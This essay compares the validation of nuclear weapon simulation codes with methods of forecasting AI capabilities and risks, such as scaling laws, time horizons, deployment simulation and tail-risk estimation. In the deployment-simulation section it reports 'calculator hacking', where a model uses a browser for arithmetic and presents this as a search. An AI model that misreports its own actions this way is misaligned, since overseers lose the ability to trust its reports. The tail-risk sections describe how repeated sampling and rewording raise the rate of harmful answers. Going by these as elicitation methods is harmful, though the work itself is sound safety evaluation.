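During a test, instruments measured the gamma rays, neutrons and X-rays from the explosion, and chemists later analysed the radioactive products. These records were not made for checking simulation codes, and the surviving archive is mostly oscilloscope traces, film, chemical samples and paper. The same committee examined how the laboratories use the archive and reported in a July 2009 letter (National Academies 2009).

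Physicists used to work backwards from an oscilloscope trace to the radiation that had caused it. The committee found that they now also start with the radiation that the code predicts, calculate the current that the sensors and cables would have produced, and compare it directly with the current that the oscilloscope recorded. This requires younger scientists to learn the limits of what the instruments could measure.

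Checking simulation codes against past nuclear explosions uncovered errors in the reported data, the earlier analysis and the codes. Some long-standing disagreements between code and test came from mistakes in the records. The two design laboratories also inferred systematically different yields from radioactive products, because they used different methods to convert the measured products into a number of fissions. So a code may be right even when it disagrees with the recorded result of a past explosion. A code may also agree with a faulty record for the wrong reason, if the designers calibrated it to that record.

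The archive also had gaps. Some designers' notebooks were missing, and some data was kept in individual scientists' safes. The records of the early tests were the least complete, although those tests were more likely to include failures and anomalies, which are especially useful for checking a code. The laboratories also had no formal system for ensuring that corrections reached everyone who had used the faulty data. The committee nevertheless thought that the laboratories were using the archive carefully and well.

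### Five limits on the codes

The committee listed five things that kept the codes from simulating a warhead accurately:

1. The codes left out some physical phenomena, including some that scientists had recognised as potentially important and perhaps others that nobody had recognised.
2. They represented some other phenomena only crudely.
3. Even the best supercomputers of the time, and those expected soon, lacked the memory and speed to solve the best available equations on small enough cells.
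4. The data on materials were imprecise.
5. There were few experimental data for judging how accurate the results were.

If the usual account of Castle Bravo is right, the lithium-7 reaction was a phenomenon of the first kind.

The laboratories had put most of their effort into the fourth limit. They varied the uncertain inputs, ran the code many times and observed how much the output changed. The committee pointed out that this often relies on an unstated assumption that a code that mispredicts the explosion still correctly predicts how the explosion responds to changes. It also found that the laboratories did not in practice estimate the errors due to cell size. Those errors were mixed up with errors in the physics, so scientists could attribute a discrepancy to one when the other had caused it.

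Laboratory staff later produced evidence that the emphasis was wrong. In a study they presented to the National Academies for the 2013 review, they separately varied the inputs, the equations and the numerical methods in one code's simulation of an implosion. All three made a significant difference, but the inputs mattered least. In another case, replacing an old equation of state with a more modern one made the results less accurate, and the staff had to reconsider the change. The reviewers took this as a good sign, because the scientists had found the problem and were revising their views.

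The 2009 committee's most important point was that scientists can find out how far the equations depart from nature only by comparing the code's results with experiments. Those comparisons cover only experiments that have already been done. For a new problem, the committee wrote, it is not clear how to estimate the code's accuracy or how to measure the problem's similarity to those already tested. Scientists have to rely heavily on judgement for both.

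### The energy balance problem

In the 1960s Livermore developed its first codes that could simulate moving matter and radiation in two dimensions. When physicists applied them to nuclear tests, some energy seemed to be missing, which would violate the conservation of energy. Something had to be wrong with the codes or with how physicists interpreted the tests. According to Miller, the problem defeated some of the cleverest physicists for five decades.

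Weapons development continued anyway. Designers routinely calibrated their codes to individual tests, which probably made the results match without explaining where the energy had gone. They could also check their work by exploding the next device. After 1992 they could no longer do so, and Miller says that solving the energy problem then became important.

The Livermore physicist Omar Hurricane received the Department of Energy's Lawrence Award for 2009. The DOE Office of Science's *Omar Hurricane, 2009* attributes the award to work on a "longstanding nuclear weapons physics anomaly", very probably the energy balance problem. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Omar Hurricane wins E.O. Lawrence Award*, he led a team whose problem involved two very different areas of physics. The team had to identify the processes involved, build computational tools to predict their effects,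 and then run experiments to check the predictions. Miller, the laboratory director who nominated him, had worked on the same anomaly nearly 30 years earlier.

This is the best public example of scientists replacing an adjustable parameter with a physical explanation, and they did it without a nuclear test. But the details are classified, and the public praise comes from the laboratory that did the work. Its head of weapons, Bruce Goodwin, said that the team had produced a physics-based way to predict warhead performance across a wide range of conditions. Four years later, the code developers told the 2013 reviewers that they still could not robustly predict several key phenomena without calibrating the code to the specific problem. These included energy flows and boost, in which a small amount of fusion in the primary increases its fission. Perhaps the solution covered only part of the energy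 flow, or developers had not yet added it to all the codes. Miller wrote in 2025 that many anomalies now have explanations and that physicists have removed significant adjustments from the codes, but that more work remains.

### Ten million times more computing

Money could most directly reduce the third of the five limits. Reis and colleagues recount that in 1993 the programme's planners estimated they had ten years to build computers 10,000 times faster than the best then available, because the last experts with experience of underground testing would soon retire and the weapons were ageing. Speeds would have to double about every nine months, twice as fast as the computer industry's already optimistic expectation. The laboratories worked with manufacturers on machines that divide a calculation among thousands of processors, and they met the target of 100 trillion calculations per second.

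The laboratories completed the first three-dimensional simulation of a full weapon in the early 2000s, on what was then the world's fastest computer (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Livermore, Los Alamos labs complete first 3-D simulation of full-system nuclear weapon*). By 2016, Livermore's Sequoia computer could do 17,000 trillion calculations per second. Its current computer, El Capitan, can do more than 1.7 million trillion. According to Miller, computing power grew by a factor of ten million over thirty years.

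Ten million times more computing allows a three-dimensional simulation to use cells only about 56 times narrower. Halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by eight and usually requires time steps half as long, so the work grows sixteenfold. If the scientists also use the extra computing to go from two dimensions to three, with a thousand layers of cells in the new direction, the cells can be only about ten times narrower.

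Simulating an explosion in three dimensions is worth the extra computing. The 2009 committee singled out turbulence, which affects how materials mix and which one- and two-dimensional codes represent badly. Faster computers also let physicists include processes they knew were important but previously had to leave out. In fiscal year 2024, high-resolution three-dimensional calculations helped explain anomalies in stockpile weapons, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025). But more computing cannot supply missing measurements or reveal a process that nobody has thought of.

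Simulation has also uncovered at least one serious fault. Livermore scientists simulated a warhead from leaving storage to reaching its target and found flaws that would have made it "fail catastrophically", in Goodwin's words. Popular Science's *Advanced Supercomputer Models Supplant Real-World Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2011), citing the Washington Post, adds that the military had since fixed the problem. The flaws concerned the weapon's ballistics rather than its explosion, so an underground nuclear test would probably not have revealed them, and finding them is only weak evidence that the codes model the explosion correctly.

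### Hopkins and Sharp against Miller

John Hopkins and David Sharp, who both worked at Los Alamos, make the clearest case against relying on the codes in *The Scientific Foundation for Assessing the Nuclear Performance of Weapons* (2019). They accept that the codes have improved and that a truly predictive one may be possible, but they object that nobody would know when they had it. They argue that only a record of correct predictions, made before the event, can show unequivocally that a code can be trusted. Nobody can build such a record for today's weapons without nuclear tests.

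Hopkins and Sharp argue that old tests can't fill the gap because nearly all the devices tested were newly made, while the weapons now in the stockpile have aged and engineers have replaced some of their parts. They add that a small change can have a large effect. Designers often had to get the required yield from a warhead with tight limits on size and weight, and a minor defect in such a highly optimised design can seriously harm its performance.

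They also think the standard of proof is getting weaker. The laboratories once had "decisive, direct evidence of proper performance", but without tests come to accept the "absence of evidence of unacceptable performance". If nobody has found a problem that needs a test, there may be no such problem, or there may be one that only a test would reveal, as was the case with some serious problems in the past.

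Miller was answering a later article by Mark Schneider, but one sentence he disputes comes word for word from Hopkins and Sharp, who wrote that nobody has shown, or can show without tests, that they can predict how weapons will perform in their current state. Miller replies that the programme makes such predictions regularly. Scientists can measure the ageing of high explosive directly. They can study other effects in smaller experiments, where the equations are known to hold at different scales, or compare the internal structure of aged and new materials. In every case so far, he says, the assessed risk has been minimal, and a nuclear test would not have reduced it substantially.

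He argues more broadly that explosions never certified weapons, because there were always too few for statistics. Certification depended on judgement, informed by calculation and other experiments. The 3/n bound shows he is right that there were too few. But Hopkins and Sharp want tests mainly to check the codes and the people who use them, and a single explosion can be enough for that, as it was with Bravo.

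Miller's stronger reply is that today's codes match all the tests of broad categories of warhead, often without significant changes in calibration. Designers used to recalibrate for each test. Suppose, to simplify, that each test yields one number. With four adjustable calibration settings, physicists can usually match any four tests, even if the code's physics is badly wrong. But such a code would be unlikely to match 46 other tests with the same settings.

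It is less clear how far this work has progressed. In the same paper, Miller writes that the programme is "rapidly moving" from matching the test history of a single warhead design to matching broad categories, which suggests the work is unfinished. He also says that no single approach can yet reproduce the entire archive. Moreover, the developers of a code know the results of all the old tests. Even if they never use a particular test to adjust a parameter, they may keep a version of the physics that matches it and drop one that does not. Comparison with old tests is therefore weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, even when there are many tests.

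Hopkins and Sharp establish that nobody has checked the codes against the explosion of a weapon in its present state, and Miller concedes that no such explosion has taken place. But they do not show that any weapon has become less reliable, and they overstate how firm the old standard was, because the tested device usually differed from the deployed weapon. Miller shows that the codes have much more support than they did in 1992, but his evidence concerns the conditions that the old tests covered, and most of it is classified.

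In *Tickling the Sleeping Dragon's Tail*, a report from outside the three weapons laboratories, Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich (2021) take a middle position. They review the surprises that nuclear tests produced and conclude that maintaining the stockpile does not require testing at present, though it might one day. They want American leaders to admit more openly that stewardship has limits and could fail, and to make military plans that allow for weapons of uncertain reliability. That seems reasonable, because the evidence is good but cannot be completed.

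### The designers' judgement

Both sides agree that the final assessment is a matter of judgement, but they disagree about whether scientists can keep their judgement sound without test explosions to correct it.

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson began studying Livermore's weapons scientists in 1987. His 2015 essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test*, describes nuclear tests as a form of apprenticeship that tested the designers as well as the weapons. Managers told him that stewardship now builds and tests judgement as explosions once did. He also notes how readily the laboratory went from insisting in the 1980s that testing was essential to saying a decade later that it was not. Designers told him they were confident partly because they agreed with one another, but their agreement is weak evidence if they all learned from the same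 codes.

A retired designer told Gusterson in 1995 that an inexperienced designer with a code is like a drunk driver, sure of his judgement and wrong. Gusterson also mentions the giant laser at Livermore, where shots were producing less energy than simulation codes had predicted. The codes were too optimistic for years before the laser ignited fusion fuel in 2022, and scientists knew this only because they could fire the laser and measure the result.

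Miller shares part of this worry. He names overconfidence as the main risk at the laboratories and asks whether the people making the judgements understand what they do not know. He doubts that a few demonstration tests would help, because they would probably work and might make designers overconfident. He thinks designers would learn humility only from a large programme that attempted difficult designs and allowed for failure, and that such a programme would cost too much for what it achieved.

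### Closeness to the tested record

Scientists can rely less on judgement if they change the weapons less. Ray Kidder, a Livermore designer who publicly dissented from his laboratory in the 1980s, argued that the United States could stop testing if it replaced ageing weapons with identical copies of tested designs. According to Gusterson, Russia took a similar approach, while American weapons change as scientists refurbish them. Kidder later criticised stewardship because of these changes. Hopkins and Sharp agree that newly made weapons would avoid the problem of ageing, but say that the United States could make only very small numbers of them.

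Even copies of the same design differ within manufacturing tolerances, so somebody has to decide which differences matter. At Los Alamos, J. Mercer-Smith organised the data from several hundred underground tests, partly to help new designers find the "near neighbour" of a weapon they were studying. The National Academies committee admired the work but pointed out that a past test may be "near" either because its device resembled the weapon or because it revealed a sensitivity to some phenomenon that could also cause trouble in the weapon. Tests of the second kind may involve devices that look quite different, so a designer who searches only for similar devices could miss them.

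The physics also makes closeness hard to judge. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Stockpile Stewardship Program* says the details that affect performance are often "nonlinearly cross-coupled". The effect of one change can therefore depend on others, and changes that are harmless separately may be harmful together. Designers can compensate by increasing margins, which leaves more room for error in the calculation. Miller says they have done this whenever necessary, using methods that do not require more nuclear material.

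He says the weapons refurbished so far are no more new than a restored Chevrolet from the 1980s. The programme is just beginning to consider designs that differ in some details from anything the laboratories exploded, though he says they remain within a well-tested range. He is willing to rely on the method provided that changes stay well grounded in data from past tests and margins are sufficient. Designers have no agreed measure of how far a new design is from those data, so they must judge for themselves whether it meets his condition.

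## Forecasting AI capabilities from earlier and smaller systems

Nobody has equations that predict what an AI model will be able to do, so forecasters measure existing models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the next model. The computer codes that simulate nuclear weapons also have adjustable parameters, but known physics limits what they can output. In a fitted curve every parameter is adjustable, and the main reason to expect the curve to continue is that it has continued so far.

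### Scaling laws

The best-established curve relates the size of a training run to the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over many passages. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

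The most widely used formula, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues set out in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), is, in slightly simpler notation:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers train small models, fit E, A, B, α and β to the models' losses, and then use the formula to predict a planned large model's loss from its N and D.

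Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the training compute C is about 6ND. With a fixed budget, a developer can have a bigger model or more data. The best split is the one at which 1% more of either would reduce the loss equally. With that split, loss falls as a power of compute:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

If α and β are both 0.3, the exponent is −0.15. Ten times as much compute then removes about 29% of the avoidable loss, and a hundred times as much removes about half.

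The two most influential scaling studies disagreed about how developers should use additional computing power. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) concluded that they should increase parameters much faster than training data. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) found that the two should grow at the same rate. By then, several developers had followed the first paper and trained large models on too little text. Later researchers traced the disagreement to methods that matter most in small models, such as how to count parameters and tune the training settings.

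Lourie and colleagues think tuning matters most. They fitted the formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they saw no law. With 64 combinations the law appeared but was imprecise, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Their largest test model was only about eight times bigger than the largest they had used for fitting, yet they warn that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors. Frontier models are far larger than any in their experiment.

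### From loss to tasks

A developer could forecast a model's loss exactly and still not know whether the model could write malicious code. The developer would also have to work out how performance on a task depends on the loss, and this second step is much less reliable.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 of them, or 39%, performance improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, it got worse, went up and down, was too noisy to extrapolate, showed no trend or improved suddenly. Small changes in method also affected the trend. On one test of common sense, performance followed a clean curve in one study but rose and fell in another, which had formatted the task differently.

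Sudden improvement is the most worrying pattern for safety, because the small models all fail, which leaves forecasters with no trend to extend. It can happen even if the underlying skill improves gradually. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model must get every one right. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, it completes the task less than once in a thousand attempts. At 90% it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Forecasters can sometimes avoid the problem by scoring the steps separately, but only if they know what the steps are.

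Some evidence suggests that the loss is more informative than this. Lourie and colleagues cite a finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size and design, as long as they were trained on the same data. But developers usually change the data from one generation to the next. Averaging the loss over all tokens also hides changes that matter for particular tasks, so *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict task performance from the losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the network's predictions were 44% better than those of the usual curves. But a forecaster who uses this method relies on a neural network that nobody fully understands to predict the performance of another.

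### Forecasting benchmark scores

Forecasters can extrapolate from earlier models' scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to compare models, without using the loss. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of doing this on 38 models and chose a two-step method. It first uses a model's release date to predict how highly people will rate it in head-to-head comparisons with other models, and then predicts the benchmark score from that rating.

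Early in 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used their method to forecast results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. They expected the best agents to solve 87% by the start of 2026, and agents with little elicitation to solve 54%. The best result at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. They had warned that the method might be too conservative because it did not account for the recent practice of letting models compute for longer before answering, but the forecast for the best agents was slightly too high.

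Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, was reporting on a survey in which 421 people forecast the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. These were the median forecasts:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
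| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

This is a good record, but it covers only one year and slightly overstates the forecasters' skill. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced results for its o3 model that raised the best scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath, so some respondents had less progress left to predict. Most respondents also found the survey through the newsletter and social media posts of a group that follows AI closely, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. People who expect such rapid progress might forecast well in any year when AI advances quickly.

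The forecasters did worse on questions more closely related to dangerous capabilities. Their largest benchmark error was on Cybench, where they were 20 points too low. They gave a median probability of 30% that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high within the year, and OpenAI did so. A single event can't refute a 30% forecast, but Epoch AI found from the respondents' explanations that many had not expected models to give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

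Another panel was probably too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's post *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a survey from late 2025. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a test of difficult programming, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems, but a comment below the post points out that this meant solving five of only 15. With so few problems, its true success rate could be between about 12% and 62%, so this result alone is weak evidence of a large error. But the institute had earlier found that experts underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, so the error is probably not just chance.

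### Time horizons

A benchmark stops being useful once models solve nearly everything in it. Different benchmarks also have no common unit, and it is hard to know what a score of 82% on Cybench implies about a model's ability to attack a company. METR tried to solve both problems by measuring tasks in terms of how long they take people.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is predicted to complete with 50% probability, measured by how long the task takes a person. Testers measure how long skilled people take to complete a range of software tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, they then run each model about eight times on every task and fit a curve that predicts its probability of success from the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%.

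A model's time horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. Suppose that a model's odds of success halve whenever the task becomes twice as long, and that its 50% horizon is four hours. Its odds are then 1 to 1 at four hours, 2 to 1 at two hours and 4 to 1 at one hour, so its 80% horizon is one hour. Its 99% horizon is about two and a half minutes. A company that wants dependable work would care about the 80% and 99% horizons. But an attacker who can try a hundred times may need a success rate of only 1%. On the same curve, this model reaches that rate on tasks that take a person almost 400 hours, though no existing suite has tasks long enough to check this.

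The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR has since changed its tasks and testing software. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the uncertainty ranges of the old ones, so the trend does not seem to depend much on which tasks are used.

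The measurements depend on tasks that the models fail. By May 2026, only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, and METR regarded measurements above that length as unreliable. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, its curve never crosses 50% within the data, and the horizon becomes an extrapolation too.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had reached a similar limit in its work on cybersecurity. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained target systems. The longest takes a human expert an estimated 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It also caps each model at 2.5 million tokens per task, so the published figures understate what the best models can do.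 Without the cap, those models succeed so often that nobody can calculate a horizon.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over two years, the first rate implies growth by a factor of 8 and the second by a factor of 34. The newer models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in every attempt.

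AISI had checked whether its February estimate depended too much on any one model by leaving out each in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The curve therefore described past models well, but the check could not establish whether the next ones would stay on it. AISI writes that the curve is not a prediction, and that it does not know whether the two models are an isolated jump or part of a faster trend. Anyone who had used either estimate to decide when hospitals needed stronger defences would have allowed too much time.

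### Rehearsing a release

Developers also need to forecast how often a model will misbehave once people are using it. OpenAI's method, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), is to replay old conversations, which is closer to a partial experiment than to curve-fitting. Researchers take recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying information and the model's last answer, and have the new model answer instead. An AI grader counts how many of the new answers show each kind of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

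Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report the full results in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 and fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, though they had updated their software after the model's release. They also tested the method retrospectively on earlier releases. Across all these forecasts, the median error was a factor of 1.5.

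The simulation correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 comparisons where the rate changed by at least half between one model and the next. OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused problems before, was right in 7 of the 13. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its errors were smaller than that assumption's in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

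The largest error was in forecasting what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently. With a perfect replica of the environment, their largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. If they are right, better engineering could remove much of the error. They admit that a 21-fold error limits how far anyone can rely on the current method.

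### Harmful answers too rare to sample

OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure misbehaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Rare events are a problem for any method that relies on counting. Under the 3/n bound, a million conversations without a failure are consistent with a rate of three failures per million, which would mean 3,000 a day for a service that answers a billion requests daily.

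Testers often ask a model each question only once, but models choose their words partly at random and may answer differently the next time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always gave its most likely answer, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it was sampled 10,000 times per request.

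Each request therefore has some probability of producing a harmful answer, which may be tiny. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast from a small sample how bad the worst request in a much larger number will be. Most of them work at Anthropic, and they tested its Claude models. They borrowed the method from extreme-value statistics, which engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. It works like this:

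1. For each request in the sample, find the probability p of a harmful answer.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten requests with the highest scores, and plot each score against the logarithm of the number of requests in which one so high would be expected.
4. Fit a straight line through the ten points, extend it to the number of requests expected after release, and convert the score back to a probability.

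The theory says that for many kinds of distribution the extreme scores will lie close to a straight line. In terms of the original probabilities, −ln p for the worst request then falls as a power of the number of requests. In this invented example it halves whenever the number grows tenfold:

| Number of requests | −ln p for the worst request | Probability of a harmful answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
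| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

According to this line, one request in 100,000 would produce a harmful answer more than a third of the time. A developer who tested only 1,000 requests and saw no harmful answer might still conclude that the model was safe.

For each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making it. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across their experiments, 72% were, and the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than a thousand on average. Most of these misses must have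 involved very small probabilities, because the forecasts were off by less than two percentage points on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

These figures mostly concern a proxy, the probability that a model will write one particular harmful sentence. Jones and colleagues used it because it takes little compute to calculate, although the model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled many answers to each request and searched them for a word that would indicate the harmful information. The average error was a factor of only about 1.5, which suggests that the method also works for this more realistic measure.

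Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any harmful answer by sampling from a copy of the model that they have altered to misbehave often. They then reduce the weight of each harmful answer according to how much less likely the original model is to give it. If the copy answers harmfully half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give those answers, the original's rate is about 1 in 10,000. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. However, the method requires access to the model's parameters, and so far they have tried it only on small models answering single questions.

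*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to measure much rarer events, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It treats a rare event as a chain of less rare ones and multiplies their probabilities, so three stages at one in 1,000 each give a probability of one in a billion.

All this assumes that requests after release resemble those in the sample. Jones and colleagues drew both from the same source and say that they did not study what happens when the source changes. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get around the safeguards. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), which tested 12 models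 for extreme consumption of computing resources, also found that its estimates varied substantially with the mix of prompts. Extreme-value statistics cannot correct for a determined attacker, who will choose words that no developer put in the sample.

### Training compute in the law

All these methods require testing a model. Lawmakers wanted a measure that applies before any testing, so they chose training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and places extra duties on its developer. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26. By the formula 6ND, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

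Compute is the crudest of the proxies, but it has practical advantages. A developer can calculate it before training begins, and an inspector can check it against the number of chips and how long they ran. Using it doesn't require prior agreement on which abilities are dangerous or how to test for them. A high threshold also exempts small developers, who can't afford enough compute to cross it.

The scaling laws predict loss from compute only while the data and training methods stay the same, and loss is an unreliable guide to particular abilities. Developers also keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same compute. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less compute to train than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker OpenAI model. Compute thresholds are reasonable for deciding which developers must test their models and report the results,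 but a model below the threshold may still be dangerous. Miotti's proposal to require proof of safety above a set amount of compute would also miss such models.

### Leaving the tested record

American weapons scientists keep their forecasts reliable mainly by keeping the weapons close to designs that were tested in nuclear explosions. AI developers, by contrast, mean each new frontier model to do things that no earlier model could, so forecasts matter most where there are no data. Slowing down by taking smaller steps between models would reduce the extrapolation required, but a developer in a commercial race has little reason to do so.

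AI forecasters can build up the record of advance predictions that Hopkins and Sharp found missing for today's warheads, which is a large advantage. They can publish a prediction and check it against the next model a few months later. AISI learned within half a year that its doubling times were too long, while some errors in the weapon codes lasted for decades. Benchmark forecasts and OpenAI's simulation are the most useful methods for building this record, because anyone with access to the results can score their predictions.

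The record of such forecasts is still short, and it covers only things that are safe to observe. Developers can check a forecast of a benchmark score by running the benchmark. But the only direct way to check a forecast that a released model will not help anyone make a biological weapon is to release it, and the result would come too late to inform that decision. So developers can quickly learn how accurate their methods are for common, minor failures, but they must still judge how far that accuracy carries over to rare, serious ones.

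## Experiments that stop short of the dangerous event

People who can't run a dangerous process to the end can often run part of it or a safer version. They can stop it early, replace a dangerous ingredient with a harmless one, build a smaller copy, or study one component alone. American nuclear weapons scientists do all of these. Researchers who want to know whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon do some of them too, because nobody is allowed to try the whole process.

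### When a part can stand in for the whole

Results from the pieces are good evidence about the whole process only under certain conditions:

- The pieces cover every step that matters, which Castle Bravo's designers probably failed to ensure.
- Each piece behaves in the experiment as it would in the real process, or differs in a way that a known law can correct.
- The experimenters know how the pieces combine, including how a change in one affects the next.
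- Somebody has compared the stand-in with the real event at least a few times. Otherwise the connection between them is an assumption.

Physics sometimes provides the correcting law. When explosive drives a metal hard enough, the metal flows almost like a liquid. If friction and heat flow are negligible, its motion follows

ρ(∂v/∂t + v·∇v) = −∇p

where ρ is density, v is velocity and p is pressure. The left side is mass times acceleration for a small volume of material, and the right side is the push from differences in pressure. Now build the device at half size and suppose that everything happens in half the time. Velocities stay the same, because distance and time have both halved, and so do densities and pressures. Both sides of the equation double, because the same changes now take place over half the distance or in half the time. The equation still holds, so the small device reproduces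 the motion of the large one. The smaller experiments that Miller cites as evidence about ageing rely on this kind of scaling.

The rule fails for any process that has its own fixed length or duration. In a half-size copy, the term for friction within the fluid quadruples while the others double, so friction counts for twice as much relative to them. Neutrons in plutonium travel a certain average distance before they hit a nucleus, and that distance does not shrink with the device, so a larger share of them escape from a small copy before splitting a nucleus. This makes the copy safer, but experimenters cannot use it to learn how the full-size chain reaction would go.

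### Plutonium without a chain reaction

In a chain reaction, each fission causes k further fissions on average. If k stays below 1, the reaction dies out, and a single fission leads to 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) fissions in all, or ten when k = 0.9. If k is above 1, the number of fissions keeps growing until the plutonium blows itself apart. A subcritical experiment keeps k below 1 throughout. In American policy, "zero yield" means that k may never exceed 1, so some atoms can still split.

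The laboratories conduct these experiments in tunnels under the Nevada site. Instruments record how the plutonium's surface moves, from which scientists work out how the metal responds to the sudden pressure from chemical explosive. They can use the results to check the code's data on plutonium and part of its calculation of the early compression, but not anything that depends on a growing chain reaction, including the yield.

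Experiments with k slightly above 1, like those of the 1958–61 moratorium, would come closer to the real event. Miller considers them unreasonably expensive for the data they provide, because a test reveals less as its yield falls. He thinks subcritical experiments with good instruments are significantly more important. If he is right, the United States would gain little by abandoning its zero-yield standard to conduct very small nuclear tests.

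For imaging experiments, engineers build a mock-up of the primary with another heavy metal in place of plutonium. They detonate its explosive and send a very short, intense flash of X-rays through it. The image shows the metal's shape and density at that instant, and physicists compare it with the one the code predicts. The comparison tests how well the code models the explosive and the metal's inward motion. But no substitute behaves exactly like plutonium, which changes its crystal structure several times as it warms.

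Imaging experiments use a realistic arrangement with a substitute metal, while subcritical experiments use the real metal, usually in a smaller or simpler arrangement. Only the code combines the two, and if it does so incorrectly, the mistake could go undetected in both sets of experiments.

### Fusion in a laboratory

Chemical explosives cannot reach the temperatures of the later stages of a nuclear explosion. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), the giant laser at Livermore, comes close to them in a tiny volume. Its 192 beams enter a metal cylinder about a centimetre long and heat the walls, which give off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the outside of a capsule a few millimetres across, and the recoil crushes the heavy hydrogen inside until its nuclei fuse. At ignition, the fusion heats the fuel enough to drive more fusion.

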